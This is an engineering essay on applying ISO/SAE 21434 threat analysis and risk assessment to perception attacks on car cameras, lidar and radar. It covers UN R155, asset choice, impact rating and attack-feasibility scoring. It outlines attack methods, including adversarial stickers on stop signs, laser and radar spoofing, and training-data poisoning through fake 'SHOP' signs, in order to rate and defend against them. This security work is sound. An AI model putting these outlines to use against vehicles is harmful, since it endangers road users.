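# Threat analysis and risk assessment of attacks on vehicle cameras, lidar and radar under ISO/SAE 21434

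## What the standard asks for and what a perception attack is

ISO/SAE 21434 is an international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, published it in August 2021. Carmakers and their suppliers use it to manage the risk of attacks on a vehicle's electronics, from concept to decommissioning. Its core procedure is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Engineers work out what an attacker could do to a vehicle, rate how much harm it would cause and how easily the attacker could do it, then decide how to treat the risk.

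Most published TARA methods deal with networks, software and system architecture. But a vehicle that steers or brakes for its driver also depends on cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser light. An attacker can mislead these sensors without breaking into any computer. For instance, stickers on a stop sign can make an image classifier read it as a different sign. Such perception attacks are hard to fit into a procedure developed around forged messages and stolen keys, and their rating depends heavily on which rating method the engineers choose.

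### Who uses the standard, and why a voluntary text carries weight

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), applies to the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles, including spare and aftermarket parts, if their development or modification began after the standard was published. It does not cover prototypes, nor does it cover systems outside the vehicle, such as a manufacturer's servers, although engineers may take those systems into account. The standard does not require any particular technology, and using the standard is "entirely voluntary" under SAE's rules.

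Although the standard is voluntary, regulation requires manufacturers to assess cybersecurity risk. The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation on vehicle cybersecurity, now known as UN R155, in June 2020, according to a timeline by Stroud (2025). It governs type approval, the certificate that a vehicle model needs before it can go on sale. The consolidated text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), requires a manufacturer to perform an "exhaustive risk assessment" of the vehicle type, covering the vehicle's individual elements, their interactions and their interactions with external systems. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer skipped the assessment or left out any of the threats in the regulation's Annex 5. The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026,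 according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the security vendor VicOne.

The authority has to test a sample of the manufacturer's security measures, and the regulation directs it to focus on risks that the manufacturer rated high in that assessment. The authority is therefore less likely to test for an attack that the manufacturer rated as a low risk.

UN R155 does not require manufacturers to follow ISO/SAE 21434. It mentions the standard once, in a footnote, as an example of the risk-assessment knowledge that an authority's staff should have. In practice the two are more closely connected. An official interpretation document, still a draft when Mackay (2021) described it in slides for General Motors, includes an annex that matches the regulation's requirements to the standard, and Mackay concluded that the standard was "a safe attestation option". Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain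 approval under the regulation, as the British Vehicle Certification Agency explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, and they pass security requirements down to their suppliers. A camera or radar maker therefore meets UN R155 mostly through its contracts. This may change, because in May 2026 the UN group responsible for the regulation set up a sub-group on approving components separately (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

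### From EVITA to the present edition

Much of the procedure is older than the standard. EVITA, a research project that the European Commission co-funded from 2008, set out to protect the networks inside cars. Its partners included BMW, Bosch and Continental. In *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks based on dark-side scenarios*, Ruddle, Ward and colleagues (2009) took the injury classes of a draft safety standard and added privacy, financial and operational harm, which gave the four kinds of impact still in use. They rated the difficulty of an attack with a scheme borrowed from the evaluation of computer security products, which adds up points for the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment the attack needs. "External manipulation of sensor input" scored 3 points, all for the knowledge of the system that the attacker would need, which put it in the easiest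 of their five classes.

HEAVENS, a later risk model, used four of the same five factors and left out time. SAE's J3061, a guidebook on vehicle cybersecurity published in January 2016, referred to HEAVENS as one possible approach. A joint ISO and SAE group then spent about five years on a full standard, which replaced J3061.

The changes that HEAVENS needed to conform to the new text show most clearly what that text added. Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson (2021) counted twelve in *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0*. Users of HEAVENS had rated the threat to each asset directly, whereas the standard requires them to trace the attacker's steps and rate the whole sequence. Lautenbach and colleagues considered this more realistic but noted that it takes much longer. HEAVENS also mainly counted harm to the manufacturer, while the standard puts the road user first, on the reasoning that different organisations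 will reach more similar results if they all assess harm from the road user's perspective.

The 2021 first edition is still in force, and work on a second has barely begun. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025), who co-convenes the joint working group, expected development to start in 2026 and last at least three years. The group decided to keep the scope and structure and to leave external systems out. It also plans more guidance on TARA, with at least two worked examples so that readers do not treat a single example as a template. The training company Omnex (2026) expects publication in the second quarter of 2029, but that date may change.

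Two companion documents have delayed the revision. One, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, introduces targeted attack feasibility, the rating an attack should have once protective measures are in place. A customer could use it to tell a supplier how strong those measures must be. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, expected publication in early 2026, but the German standards body's catalogue, DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026), listed the document as a draft with a July 2026 edition date.

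### The TARA activities, step by step

A TARA starts from an item, which is the component or set of components that implements a function at the level of the whole vehicle, such as braking. The engineers describe what the item does, what it consists of, where its boundary is and what they assume about its surroundings. *Cybersecurity Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment for Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (Xie and Wang, 2026) works through an example in which the item is "unlocking with a Bluetooth key", which includes the Bluetooth receiver and the controllers that open the doors. The car's diagnostic socket plays no part in unlocking, but it belongs in the description of the surroundings because an attacker could get in through it.

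Next the engineers identify assets. ISO/SAE define an asset as an "object that has value, or contributes to value", and each asset has properties worth protecting, usually confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) gives the example of messages that carry commands to the brakes. These messages need integrity, meaning that nobody should be able to alter or invent them. Losing that property leads to a damage scenario, an adverse consequence that affects a road user. In this example, the car brakes fully at high speed when nobody asked it to and collides with another vehicle. "Road user" includes pedestrians, cyclists and the vehicle's owner.

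A threat scenario states how the asset could lose its cybersecurity property. In the braking case, someone forges messages on the CAN bus, the shared wiring that carries messages between a car's controllers, so the messages that reach the brake controller are no longer trustworthy. The threat scenario describes the cause of the harm in the damage scenario, and a single threat can lead to several kinds of damage.

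The engineers then rate the impact of the damage scenario. They judge the harm in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy) and rate each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The sophistication of the attack does not affect these ratings. Breier and Hou (2026) write in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* that a sophisticated laboratory technique against a low-value asset remains a low-impact scenario. The converse matters for perception attacks, because a sticker that causes a fatal crash has a severe impact however little the sticker cost.

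The next step is to find the attack paths. ISO/SAE define an attack path as a "set of deliberate actions to realize a threat scenario". For the forged brake command, one path might run from the diagnostic socket through a gateway that fails to filter traffic to the brake network. Another might begin with a flaw in the car's mobile data connection. The analyst then rates the attack feasibility of each path as very low, low, medium or high, according to how easily someone could carry it out. Where several paths realise the same threat scenario, the standard suggests using the highest rating, because an attacker can choose the easiest path.

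Impact and feasibility together determine a risk value from 1 (lowest) to 5. The engineers then choose a treatment, which can be to avoid the risk by removing its source, reduce it, share it (through a contract or insurance, for example) or retain it. If they decide to reduce the risk, they set a cybersecurity goal. For the brakes, the goal might be that the controller accepts only authenticated messages. If the organisation shares the risk, or retains it based on certain assumptions, it records its reasons in a cybersecurity claim, which it can later monitor.

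UN R155 requires manufacturers to keep the risk assessment current and to watch for new attacks after the vehicles are on the road, so a newly published attack on a sensor is a reason to review an old rating.

### What the standard fixes and what it leaves open

Every provision in ISO/SAE 21434 is labeled as a requirement (RQ), a recommendation (RC) or a permission (PM). The requirements fix the activities and the scales, while most of the methods appear in recommendations or in annexes of examples. Abouelnaga and Jakobs write that the standard presents "WHAT, not HOW".

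| Activity | Fixed | Left to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenarios and attack paths | Engineers must identify both | The technique, such as expert discussion, checklists of threat types or attack trees |
| Impact rating | Four categories and four levels, with the safety levels taken from the functional safety standard ISO 26262 | Extra categories, such as the manufacturer's own losses |
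| Attack feasibility rating | Four levels, from very low to high | The method; Annex G has three examples |
| Risk value | A whole number from 1 to 5 | A matrix or a formula; Annex H has an example matrix |
| Risk treatment | Avoid, reduce, share or retain | Which risk values are acceptable |

The freedom in the feasibility row has the largest consequences for sensors. Annex G illustrates three recommended ways to produce the rating: attack potential, which is the points scheme that EVITA borrowed; the exploitability part of CVSS, a scoring system from information technology; and the attack vector alone, which is the route the attacker takes to the target. In *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting draw on their experience of assessing companies against the standard and report that many still use HEAVENS,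 which is none of the three. They think an assessor will treat the recommendations as the state of the art and expect a company to justify using anything else.

They also point out that the three recommended methods would hardly ever yield the same values, although each conforms to the standard. Two manufacturers can therefore follow the standard, assess the same attack and report different feasibility ratings, so a rating of "low" means little to a reader who doesn't know which method produced it.

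### How the three sensors produce a detection

A camera is a passive sensor. Its lens focuses light from the scene onto a grid of light-sensitive cells, and a processor turns their charge into a colour image, typically dozens of times a second. A neural network trained on labelled road scenes then marks regions of each image with a class, such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign", and a confidence score. Software discards regions that score below a threshold and links the rest from frame to frame, so an object usually has to persist for several frames before the vehicle reacts to it. A single image doesn't measure distance directly, so the software has to infer it from an object's apparent size, its position on the road surface or a second camera. The network relies on patterns it learned in training, which no engineer specified, so a pattern that means nothing to a person can change an object's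 class or push its score below the threshold.

The common type of lidar fires short pulses of infrared laser light and times the echoes. The distance to a surface is *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the delay, so an echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds comes from a surface 30 metres away. The unit repeats this in many directions to build a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of dots that lie on the surfaces around the car. Software removes the ground, groups the remaining dots or passes them to a neural network, and outputs a box with a position and a size for each object it detects. The receiver responds to pulses of the right wavelength that arrive at a plausible time. Some newer units vary or encode their pulses so that they can distinguish their own echoes from light sent by another source, but simpler units cannot.

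Car radar uses radio waves, usually at 76 to 81 gigahertz. Most radars transmit chirps, signals whose frequency rises steadily, and mix each echo with the chirp they are still sending. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency has risen, and the difference between the two frequencies grows with distance. If the frequency rises at a rate *S* and the difference is *f*, the distance is *cf*/(2*S*), where *c* is the speed of light. With a rise of 20 megahertz per microsecond, an object 50 metres away produces a difference of about 6.7 megahertz. Small shifts in the echo from one chirp to the next show how fast the object is approaching, and shifts between neighbouring antennas show its direction. A detection is a point where the returned energy stands out from the background. Radar works well in darkness and fog, but its resolution is low, and it cannot detect what is written on a sign.

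Many vehicles merge the output of several sensors before they act. Misleading one sensor does not always mislead the car.

### Three groups of perception attack

A perception attack is a deliberate manipulation of what a vehicle's sensors receive, or of the objects they observe, so that the vehicle perceives its surroundings incorrectly. Fog, low sun and mud on a lens can cause the same error, but they are not attacks because no one intends them. They belong to safety engineering. The definition also excludes altering images through the vehicle's network after the camera has recorded them, which is a conventional attack on data, like the forged brake message. Sorting perception attacks by what the attacker has to touch or reach is useful because the feasibility methods involve access in some form.

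In some attacks, the attacker changes an object in the scene without going near the car. A familiar example is putting stickers on a road sign. A more elaborate one is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to make a neural network misread whatever carries it. Cameras are the usual target, but an oddly shaped object can cause errors in the software that processes lidar data, and a metal reflector can give a small object a large radar echo. The attacker needs access to a public place, and the altered object affects every vulnerable vehicle that passes. Projected images, such as a picture of a pedestrian on the road, also belong in this category. They use light, but the camera records an ordinary lit surface, as it would if the picture were painted there.

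Other attackers send false light or radio signals to the sensor. A laser pointed at a camera can blind it. An attacker can make a lidar detect an obstacle that does not exist by firing pulses that arrive when the obstacle's echo would, or can flood the receiver until real echoes disappear. A transmitter that imitates a radar's chirps with a chosen delay can also create a false obstacle. Spoofing means creating false readings, and jamming means drowning out real ones. The attacker can stay some distance from the vehicle but needs a line of sight, suitable equipment and, for most spoofing, accurate timing against a target that may be moving.

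The remaining attacks require contact with the sensor. A translucent sticker on the lens puts the same marks into every image, a layer of metallic tape can block a radar, and bending a sensor's bracket by a few degrees shifts the reported position of every object. An attacker may need only a few minutes beside a parked car. In the extreme case, the attacker replaces the sensor with a doctored one, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary hardware tampering.

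Annex 5 of UN R155, the list of threats that every manufacturer must consider, covers these groups unevenly. One entry is interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors", which fits false signals. Another covers physical manipulation, including replaced sensors and altered readings, and gives the example of a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. No entry describes a change to a road sign or any other object the sensors observe, so such attacks are covered mainly by the general duty to consider "any other relevant risk". The mitigations listed for the two sensor entries are security controls for systems with remote access and measures against unauthorised access, neither of which would stop a laser pulse. Where a listed mitigation does not suit the risk, the manufacturer must find another that does. Comparing information from different sources, which the annex recommends against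 falsified data, is a promising candidate.

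## Defining the assets, threats and damage for a perception system

ISO/SAE 21434 covers the electrical and electronic systems of a vehicle. If an engineer draws a boundary around a car's camera and software, a stop sign falls outside it, even though an attacker may only need to put a few stickers on the sign. The rest of the TARA depends on how the engineer handles such attacks, because an attack is rated only if a threat scenario describes it.

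### Where the item ends

Ghosh's Ford-sponsored University of Michigan-Dearborn dissertation, *Cyber-physical Security Analysis of Teleoperated Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2024), sets up a TARA for an object classifier. This software assigns a class to each object that a car's cameras detect on or near the road. How the car uses the classifier's output depends on the car's SAE level of automation, which ranges from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the output assists a driver who watches the road throughout. At Level 3, the car drives itself under some conditions but can prompt the driver to take over. From Level 4, it has to reach a safe state without a driver's help.

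The worked example in ISO/SAE 21434 offers little guidance for a perception system. The example, reproduced in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026), concerns a headlamp system with a camera that detects approaching vehicles so that the headlamps can dip. In one threat scenario, an attacker floods the car's internal network with messages, which blocks information about approaching cars, and the lamps stay on low beam. An attacker could perhaps achieve the same thing by shining a light at the camera, but the example deals only with the data that leaves it. An engineer who used this as a template for a perception system would protect the camera's data connection but overlook attacks through its lens.

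The usual solution is to choose an asset inside the car, either the sensor data or the output of the perception software, whose integrity needs protection. The sign is then part of the attacker's route to that asset, and putting stickers on it is one step in an attack path. This is consistent with the headlamp example, where attacks also begin outside the item, at the Bluetooth, cellular and diagnostic connections.

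Whether the camera image or the perception output is the better choice of asset depends on the attack. When someone puts stickers on a sign, the camera records them accurately, and a cryptographic check on the image would succeed because nobody has altered it. The error first appears when the classifier labels the sign, so the perception output is the better choice. If someone points a laser at the lens, however, the image itself no longer matches the scene.

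Even with the right asset, "integrity" has to mean that the label is correct, and not only that nobody has altered the data. Engineers disagree about whether misleading but authentic inputs belong in a TARA or under ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault.

### The assets inside the car

Ghosh identifies seven assets and marks which of them need confidentiality, integrity and availability. Ghosh then finds threats with STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six threat classes: spoofing (posing as something else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining unauthorized rights). Ghosh judges that repudiation and elevation of privilege apply to none of the assets, and derives 23 threat scenarios from the other four classes.

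| Asset | Properties to protect | Classes of threat |
|---|---|---|
| Camera vision | Integrity, availability | Spoofing, tampering, denial of service |
| Raw image that the camera captures | All three | All four |
| Image on its way from the camera | All three | All four |
| Hardware that runs the image processing and the classifier | All three | All four |
| Image-processing code | All three | Spoofing, tampering |
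| Interface between image processing and classifier | Integrity, availability | Spoofing, tampering, denial of service |
| Classifier code | Integrity, availability | Spoofing, tampering, denial of service |

Six of the seven assets are familiar from any computer system. Perception attacks have to fit under the seventh, "camera vision", which Ghosh lists separately from the image that the camera captures. The example attack paths for tampering with camera vision are a sticker on the lens and a remote attack on the camera's automatic controls. For spoofing, the example is a light that produces lens flare or ghost images. Although Ghosh wrote the analysis with attacks such as tape on a traffic sign in mind, the tape appears only later, as an example of a very low-effort attack, and has no threat scenario of its own.

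Ghosh's analysis also has smaller gaps. It marks the image-processing code as needing confidentiality and availability but lists no disclosure or denial-of-service threat against it. Checking the properties against the threat classes takes a few minutes and would catch this sort of omission. The seven assets also leave out the classifier's output, which the car acts on.

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) define the item as a neural network in a Level 3 or 4 car that turns camera images into a list of objects or a labelled map of the scene and passes this to the planning software. They identify six assets and keep three: sensor data integrity, the behaviour of the network, and the perception outputs. They exclude the runtime environment, the calibration data, and the pipeline for training and updating the model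 because the neural network weaknesses they study do not directly affect these.

Three assets are easier to work with than seven, and these are closer to what a perception attack compromises. Two physically similar attacks nevertheless end up under different assets. A "crafted object" in the scene threatens the sensor data, while a sticker on a vehicle, which makes the network see an empty road, threatens the perception outputs. By the reasoning above, both belong with the outputs, since the camera records each of them faithfully. (The name "sensor data integrity" also merges an asset with its property, which makes it harder to ask whether availability matters as well.)

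Leaving the training pipeline out of the analysis is riskier. Pavlitska and colleagues themselves list a threat in which an attacker adds manipulated images to the training data, and they classify it under the behaviour of the network. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* describes a scenario in which an attacker manipulates what the model learns. Dede, Hamon and colleagues wrote this 2021 report for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In the scenario, an attacker puts up signs that look like stop signs but read "SHOP". Self-driving cars stop at them and report an anomaly. A human operator at the manufacturer sees that these are not traffic signs and teaches the model not to stop. After the next software update, the attacker covers the "T" on real stop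 signs with an "H" so that the cars will not stop at them.

Like the ordinary attack, this one ends with a sticker on a stop sign, but the attacker has first compromised the training process. The measures that would help, such as stricter checks on what operators feed back into the model, protect that process rather than the camera. If the asset list omits the training pipeline, the engineer has no asset to assign these measures to.

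### Damage and its impact

The standard's Annex F gives criteria for rating impact, and Ghosh quotes several. Safety impact is severe if injuries are life-threatening or fatal. Financial impact is major if the consequences are substantial but the road user can overcome them, and moderate if they are inconvenient but can be put right with limited resources. Operational impact is severe if a core vehicle function is lost or impaired. Privacy impact is moderate if the information is sensitive but hard to trace to a person, or easy to trace but not sensitive.

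Ghosh applies these criteria to six damage scenarios and stresses that the ratings are examples, which an organisation might set differently.

| Damage scenario | Category | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to occupants or other road users | Safety | Severe |
| Damage to public or personal property | Financial | Major |
| Breach of a traffic rule, for instance at a four-way stop or a pedestrian crossing | Financial | Moderate |
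| Disrupted traffic, such as congestion | Operational | Severe |
| Compromise of the classifier's intellectual property and performance | Financial | Major |
| Leak of sensitive images | Privacy | Moderate |

Some of these do not fit the criteria well. Stolen intellectual property harms the manufacturer, not road users, so it belongs in an extra category for the organisation's own assets. Breier and Hou note that the standard allows such a category. Congestion is a nuisance, but a car in a traffic jam has not lost a core function.

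The rating for traffic violations matters most for attacks on stop signs. Ghosh assigns each damage scenario a single category, based on the root of the damage, and rates a traffic violation as moderate financial damage. If the car also hits someone, the harm counts as injury, which is rated severe. The same sticker can lead to either outcome, so an analyst who recorded only the immediate result, "the car fails to stop", could rate the impact of a potentially fatal attack as moderate. Recording both damage scenarios and rating each one avoids this error, and the standard allows a separate risk value for each.

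Ghosh does carry both forward, but only because the analysis links almost every threat to every kind of damage. Each spoofing, tampering and denial-of-service threat is linked to all of the first five kinds of damage, so blinding a camera is treated as also compromising the classifier's intellectual property. No severe outcome is missed, but engineers learn little about which threat matters for which harm.

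Dede and colleagues rate the impact of altered signs and road markings as medium to high, depending on which marking the attacker chooses and what the car uses it for. Analysts therefore have to rate the impact for each sign and driving function, because neither "adversarial stickers" nor "forged messages" has a single impact.

They also record a "cascade effect", which the standard's impact levels do not capture. Under ISO/SAE 21434, an altered sign that could cause one fatal crash and a malicious update that could cause hundreds are both severe. The cascade effect is low for the altered sign, because only cars that pass it are affected, and medium for the "SHOP" attack. In their other three scenarios, an attacker intercepts data inside the car on its way to the planning software, sends malicious software from the manufacturer's servers to a whole fleet, or jams and imitates the signals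 that sensors and radios receive. The first two have a high cascade effect, since the attacker can repeat them remotely across many vehicles.

The type of object that the car misreads also matters, and Ghosh proposes estimating its effect from crash records. In December 2022, Michigan recorded 198 crashes that involved pedestrians: 23 were fatal, 37 involved a suspected serious injury, 114 a minor or possible injury, and 24 no injury. If a fatal crash scores 3, a serious injury 2, a minor or possible injury 1 and no injury 0, the average is 1.3. The same calculation gives 0.79 for cyclists and motorcyclists, 0.19 for vehicles and 0.02 for animals. These averages quantify the plausible view that failing to recognise a pedestrian is far worse than failing to recognise a deer.

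The full formula is less convincing. It multiplies severity by how common such crashes are, then adds the recovery time in months and the total cost in millions of dollars. For pedestrians, severity times frequency is about 0.03 and the cost is 259.9, so the cost largely determines the result unless someone rescales the terms. The crash records also mostly describe drivers who could see the pedestrian and may have braked. A car that has classified a pedestrian as empty road doesn't slow down, so its crashes could be worse.

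### Starting from losses instead of assets

Analysts can also find threats by working backwards from unacceptable losses, using STPA-Sec (system-theoretic process analysis for security), an extension of a safety engineering method. They list these losses and the hazards that could lead to them, model how the parts of the system control one another, and look for control actions that an attacker could make unsafe.

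Ghosh applies STPA-Sec to the same classifier. The losses range from death and injury to falling sales. The three hazards are that the car does not stop or steer appropriately for an object in its path, that it reacts to an object that is absent or insignificant, and that details of its design leak. Ghosh then looks for elements whose failure could produce these hazards, such as the classifier, the camera and the objects in the road.

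The objects have their own entry. They can cause a hazard if they have an "incorrect visual property" or if that property becomes impossible to perceive. The causes Ghosh gives include damage to the object; tape, paint or a mask on it; an image projected onto it; and a picture computed to deceive the neural network. This entry covers scene-based attacks on cameras much better than the asset list, which grouped them all under "camera vision".

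Ghosh concludes that STPA-Sec captures malicious interactions with the surroundings better, since ISO/SAE 21434 is meant for electrical and electronic assets. That is fair, but the advantage is partly due to Ghosh, who added the category that brings physical objects into the model. An analyst using the standard could do something similar by asking what the car has to observe to produce each asset. The practical difference is that, unlike a list of components, a diagram with an arrow from the road to the camera prompts people to ask who might interfere with the road.

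STPA-Sec has no built-in way to rate risk, which is a serious shortcoming because it can produce a long list of causes without indicating which to deal with first. *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*, a 2024 proposal for analysing safety and security together, classes it as purely qualitative and as not complying with the standards. Ghosh therefore uses STPA-Sec to find the causes, STRIDE to sort them into threat classes that software engineers already know, and the ISO/SAE 21434 procedure to rate them. This combination seems sensible for perception attacks, although it makes the analysis longer.

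Neither of Ghosh's analyses considers how long an error lasts. The standard questions in ordinary STPA, as listed in *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*, include whether a control action lasts too long or stops too early. Ghosh replaced them with questions about confidentiality, correct content, timing and availability, and left out duration. A classifier that misreads a sign in one image would therefore look the same in either analysis as one that misreads it for three seconds, though the car may well ignore the single error.

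### A stop sign, from sticker to missed braking

In the standard's terms, the item in an attack on a stop sign might be a camera-based classifier in a car that can drive itself through junctions.

- **Asset and property:** the integrity of the sign classes that the classifier sends to the planning software.
- **Damage scenario:** the car enters a junction without stopping and collides with crossing traffic, causing life-threatening injuries. The safety impact is severe.
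- **Threat scenario:** stickers on a stop sign lead to a loss of integrity of the sign class, which may cause the car to cross the junction without stopping.

The wording of the threat scenario follows the headlamp example, where "spoofing of a signal" leads to a loss of integrity in the lamp request and the lights may go out. The attack path comes next. Dede and colleagues describe its outline: the attacker studies the target's camera and classifier, designs a pattern and tests it, alters the sign, and waits for cars to misread it. In their version the car takes the stop sign for a speed limit and slows down instead of stopping. With the intermediate events filled in, the sequence is:

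1. The attacker obtains the car's classifier, or a similar one, and computes a pattern that changes the class of a stop sign.
2. The attacker prints the pattern and tests it at several distances and angles, and in different light.
3. The attacker sticks it on the stop sign at a chosen junction.
4. A car approaches, and the classifier reports a speed limit sign in enough consecutive images for the software to accept it.
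5. Nothing contradicts the report. The car has no map that shows a stop sign here, or it gives the camera priority.
6. The planning software does not request a stop, and the car enters the junction.
7. Another vehicle is crossing, and neither driver nor any emergency system prevents the collision.

Only the first three steps are deliberate actions by the attacker, so the attack path ends when the sticker is in place. The threat scenario occurs at step 4, when the class loses its integrity, and the damage occurs at step 7. The attack feasibility rating covers the first three steps, and the impact rating covers step 7. Neither rating covers steps 5 and 6 or the chance that another vehicle is crossing.

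This gap exists for conventional attacks too, but it is usually small. If the brake controller accepts a forged message for full braking, the car brakes. A perception attack has to get through several more layers of software, some of them designed to filter out errors.

The analysis should also include separate attack paths for a first attacker and for a follower who copies a published pattern. The follower can begin at step 3, or at a short version of step 2 to check that the pattern works on the target car.

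### From a wrong label to a crash

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined what happens in those intermediate layers by reviewing 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences for self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. For each attack, two experts independently graphed how the first error would travel through detection, tracking, prediction and planning to a physical consequence, and noted the conditions for each link. They then reconciled their graphs.

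Their graph for misread signs ends in a "rule violation", but the one for objects that vanish from the camera's view ends in a collision. The sign attack also works only in a suitable situation and if the car has no map data that contradicts the camera. Zhang and colleagues class a misread sign as an indirect error. A missed stop sign does harm only in carefully chosen circumstances, whereas a false obstacle straight ahead forces a car to brake anywhere. They add that researchers usually demonstrate the attack on stop signs, where the danger is obvious, and have studied other signs less.

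Several things can stop a perception error from causing damage. Because tracking smooths out brief mistakes, most attacks have to succeed in many consecutive images. An attack that creates or hides an object also has to work when the object is close enough to matter, which is harder because the sensor records more detail at short range. Data from another sensor may also contradict the error. For example, the camera may still detect an object that an attacker has hidden from the lidar. Only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang and colleagues tabulate had been tested against a system that fuses data from several sensors. The effect of the other 55 on such a system is unknown, so they can't be assumed to fail.

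Sensor fusion protects stop sign recognition less than pedestrian detection, because radar cannot read the sign. A map is a more useful second source for signs, and Dede and colleagues list comparison with a stored digital map among their countermeasures. This comparison can't help with a temporary stop sign at roadworks that is missing from the map.

Real driving software also differs from what researchers tend to build in the laboratory. One published attack relied on small errors in perceiving a parked car growing into large errors in its predicted path. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, did not predict paths for stationary cars, so Zhang and colleagues doubt that the attack would work there.

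Errors can also grow as they pass through the software. In an experiment on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues switched the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle". The car was still visible to the sensors, but after half a second the tracking software had discarded its history and started again with a new object, for which it had too little data to predict any movement. Creating a false vehicle within five metres of a modern lidar is difficult, but one farther away that appears to be moving into the car's path may also trigger hard braking, because the software predicts a conflict.

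It would therefore be wrong to lower the rating of every perception attack by one level just because most detection errors cause no harm. The graphs are qualitative and contain no probabilities. Zhang and colleagues asked 15 specialists to check graphs for papers the specialists had written or knew well. At least 90 per cent found the graphs correct or largely correct on each point, but only 53 per cent were satisfied with the treatment of uncertainty. The graphs are useful for finding the conditions that an attack depends on. An engineer can write those conditions into the item's assumptions ("the map contains all permanent stop signs") and then test whether they hold for the car.

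### Whether the driver should count

In many cars on the road today, the driver is the last safeguard against a crash when the car misreads a sign. A person can still recognise a stop sign with stickers on it, and brake. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, accounts for such interventions by rating a hazard on controllability, which is how likely the driver or others at risk are to avoid the harm, as well as on severity and exposure (how often the dangerous situation arises). ISO/SAE 21434 does not include controllability in its ratings.

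Some researchers want to put controllability back into the risk assessment. Bolovinou and colleagues proposed this in 2019 for Level 3 cars, and *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* follows them in an analysis of automatic emergency braking, using ISO 26262's definition of controllability alongside severity and attack feasibility. Ghosh goes further and divides the risk value by 1 + *C* + *D*, where *C* is how well someone can control the attack and *D* is how easily they can detect it, each on a scale from 0 to 2. A risk of 5 falls to 2.5 if *C* and *D* add up to 1. If both are at their maximum, a risk of 5 falls to 1 and a risk of 3 falls to 0.6, which is below the standard's scale.

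The argument for counting the driver's ability to respond is that it separates attacks the present ratings treat alike. A driver has time to respond if a false obstacle makes the car brake gently on an empty road, but not if it causes full braking in front of a lorry. If both attacks could in principle cause a death, severity alone doesn't distinguish them.

However, controllability in ISO 26262 applies to faults, which are not timed to cause harm. An attacker can pick a junction where a hedge hides the crossing traffic, and can wait until dark. An estimate of controllability based on average conditions will then be too optimistic. It also makes little sense to rely on the driver as a safeguard against an attack that disables emergency braking. Emergency braking steps in when the driver has not responded to a warning, so the attack does most harm when the driver is already failing to react.

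The answer also changes with the level of automation. Pavlitska and colleagues carry out a safety analysis alongside their TARA and rate controllability only in the former. They judge that a driver can possibly regain control after implausible outputs such as false obstacles. They assign deliberately crafted inputs to the least controllable class because a car at Level 4 or above has no driver to fall back on. They acknowledge that all their ratings rest on their own judgement. The rating for false obstacles is open to argument, but the lack of a fallback driver at Level 4 is hard to dispute.

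It seems better to leave the impact rating unchanged and record the driver's role as an assumption. The collision at the stop sign is still rated severe, because that is how bad it would be. If the manufacturer of a Level 2 car decides to retain the risk because an attentive driver will brake, it has to say so in a cybersecurity claim, which it can then check against evidence on how attentive its drivers are. If the same camera and classifier later go into a Level 4 car, the engineers can see from the written assumption that it no longer holds. They might not notice this if they had lowered the impact rating to account for the driver instead.

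## How the attack-potential rating works

Attack potential is the most demanding of the three example methods in Annex G. Engineers score an attack path on five factors and add up the points. A higher sum means the attack takes more effort and is therefore less feasible.

### A method from product evaluation

The attack-potential rating comes from ISO/IEC 18045, which describes how laboratories evaluate the security of IT products under the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. A laboratory tries to attack a finished product, scores the effort required, and reports what class of attacker the product can resist. The scoring in ISO/SAE 21434 is similar to EVITA's adaptation of this method for cars.

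Engineers often carry out a TARA before the product is finished. The time and equipment an attack requires depend on how the supplier built the part. Breier and Hou point out that the architecture does not show this, so the team has to assume it. A "very low" feasibility rating may therefore rest on an untested assumption that the part resists attack well.

The word "high" is also easy to misread. In product evaluation, a "high" attack potential means that only a capable attacker can manage the attack, while a "high" feasibility rating in ISO/SAE 21434 means that the attack is easy. For example, a sum of 22 is a high attack potential on EVITA's scale, which Abouelnaga and Jakobs summarise, but gives a low feasibility under ISO/SAE 21434.

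### The five factors and the four bands

Elapsed time is the time needed to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out. Engineers judge it against what experts know at the time of the rating, so the estimate can fall sharply when someone publishes a method. Specialist expertise is the skill the attacker needs, and knowledge of the item reflects how closely guarded the necessary information is. The window of opportunity is how much access the attacker has to the target, and for how long. Equipment covers the tools needed to find the weakness and exploit it.

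Annex G gives these example values:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day: 0; up to 1 week: 1; up to 1 month: 4; up to 6 months: 17; more than 6 months: 19 |
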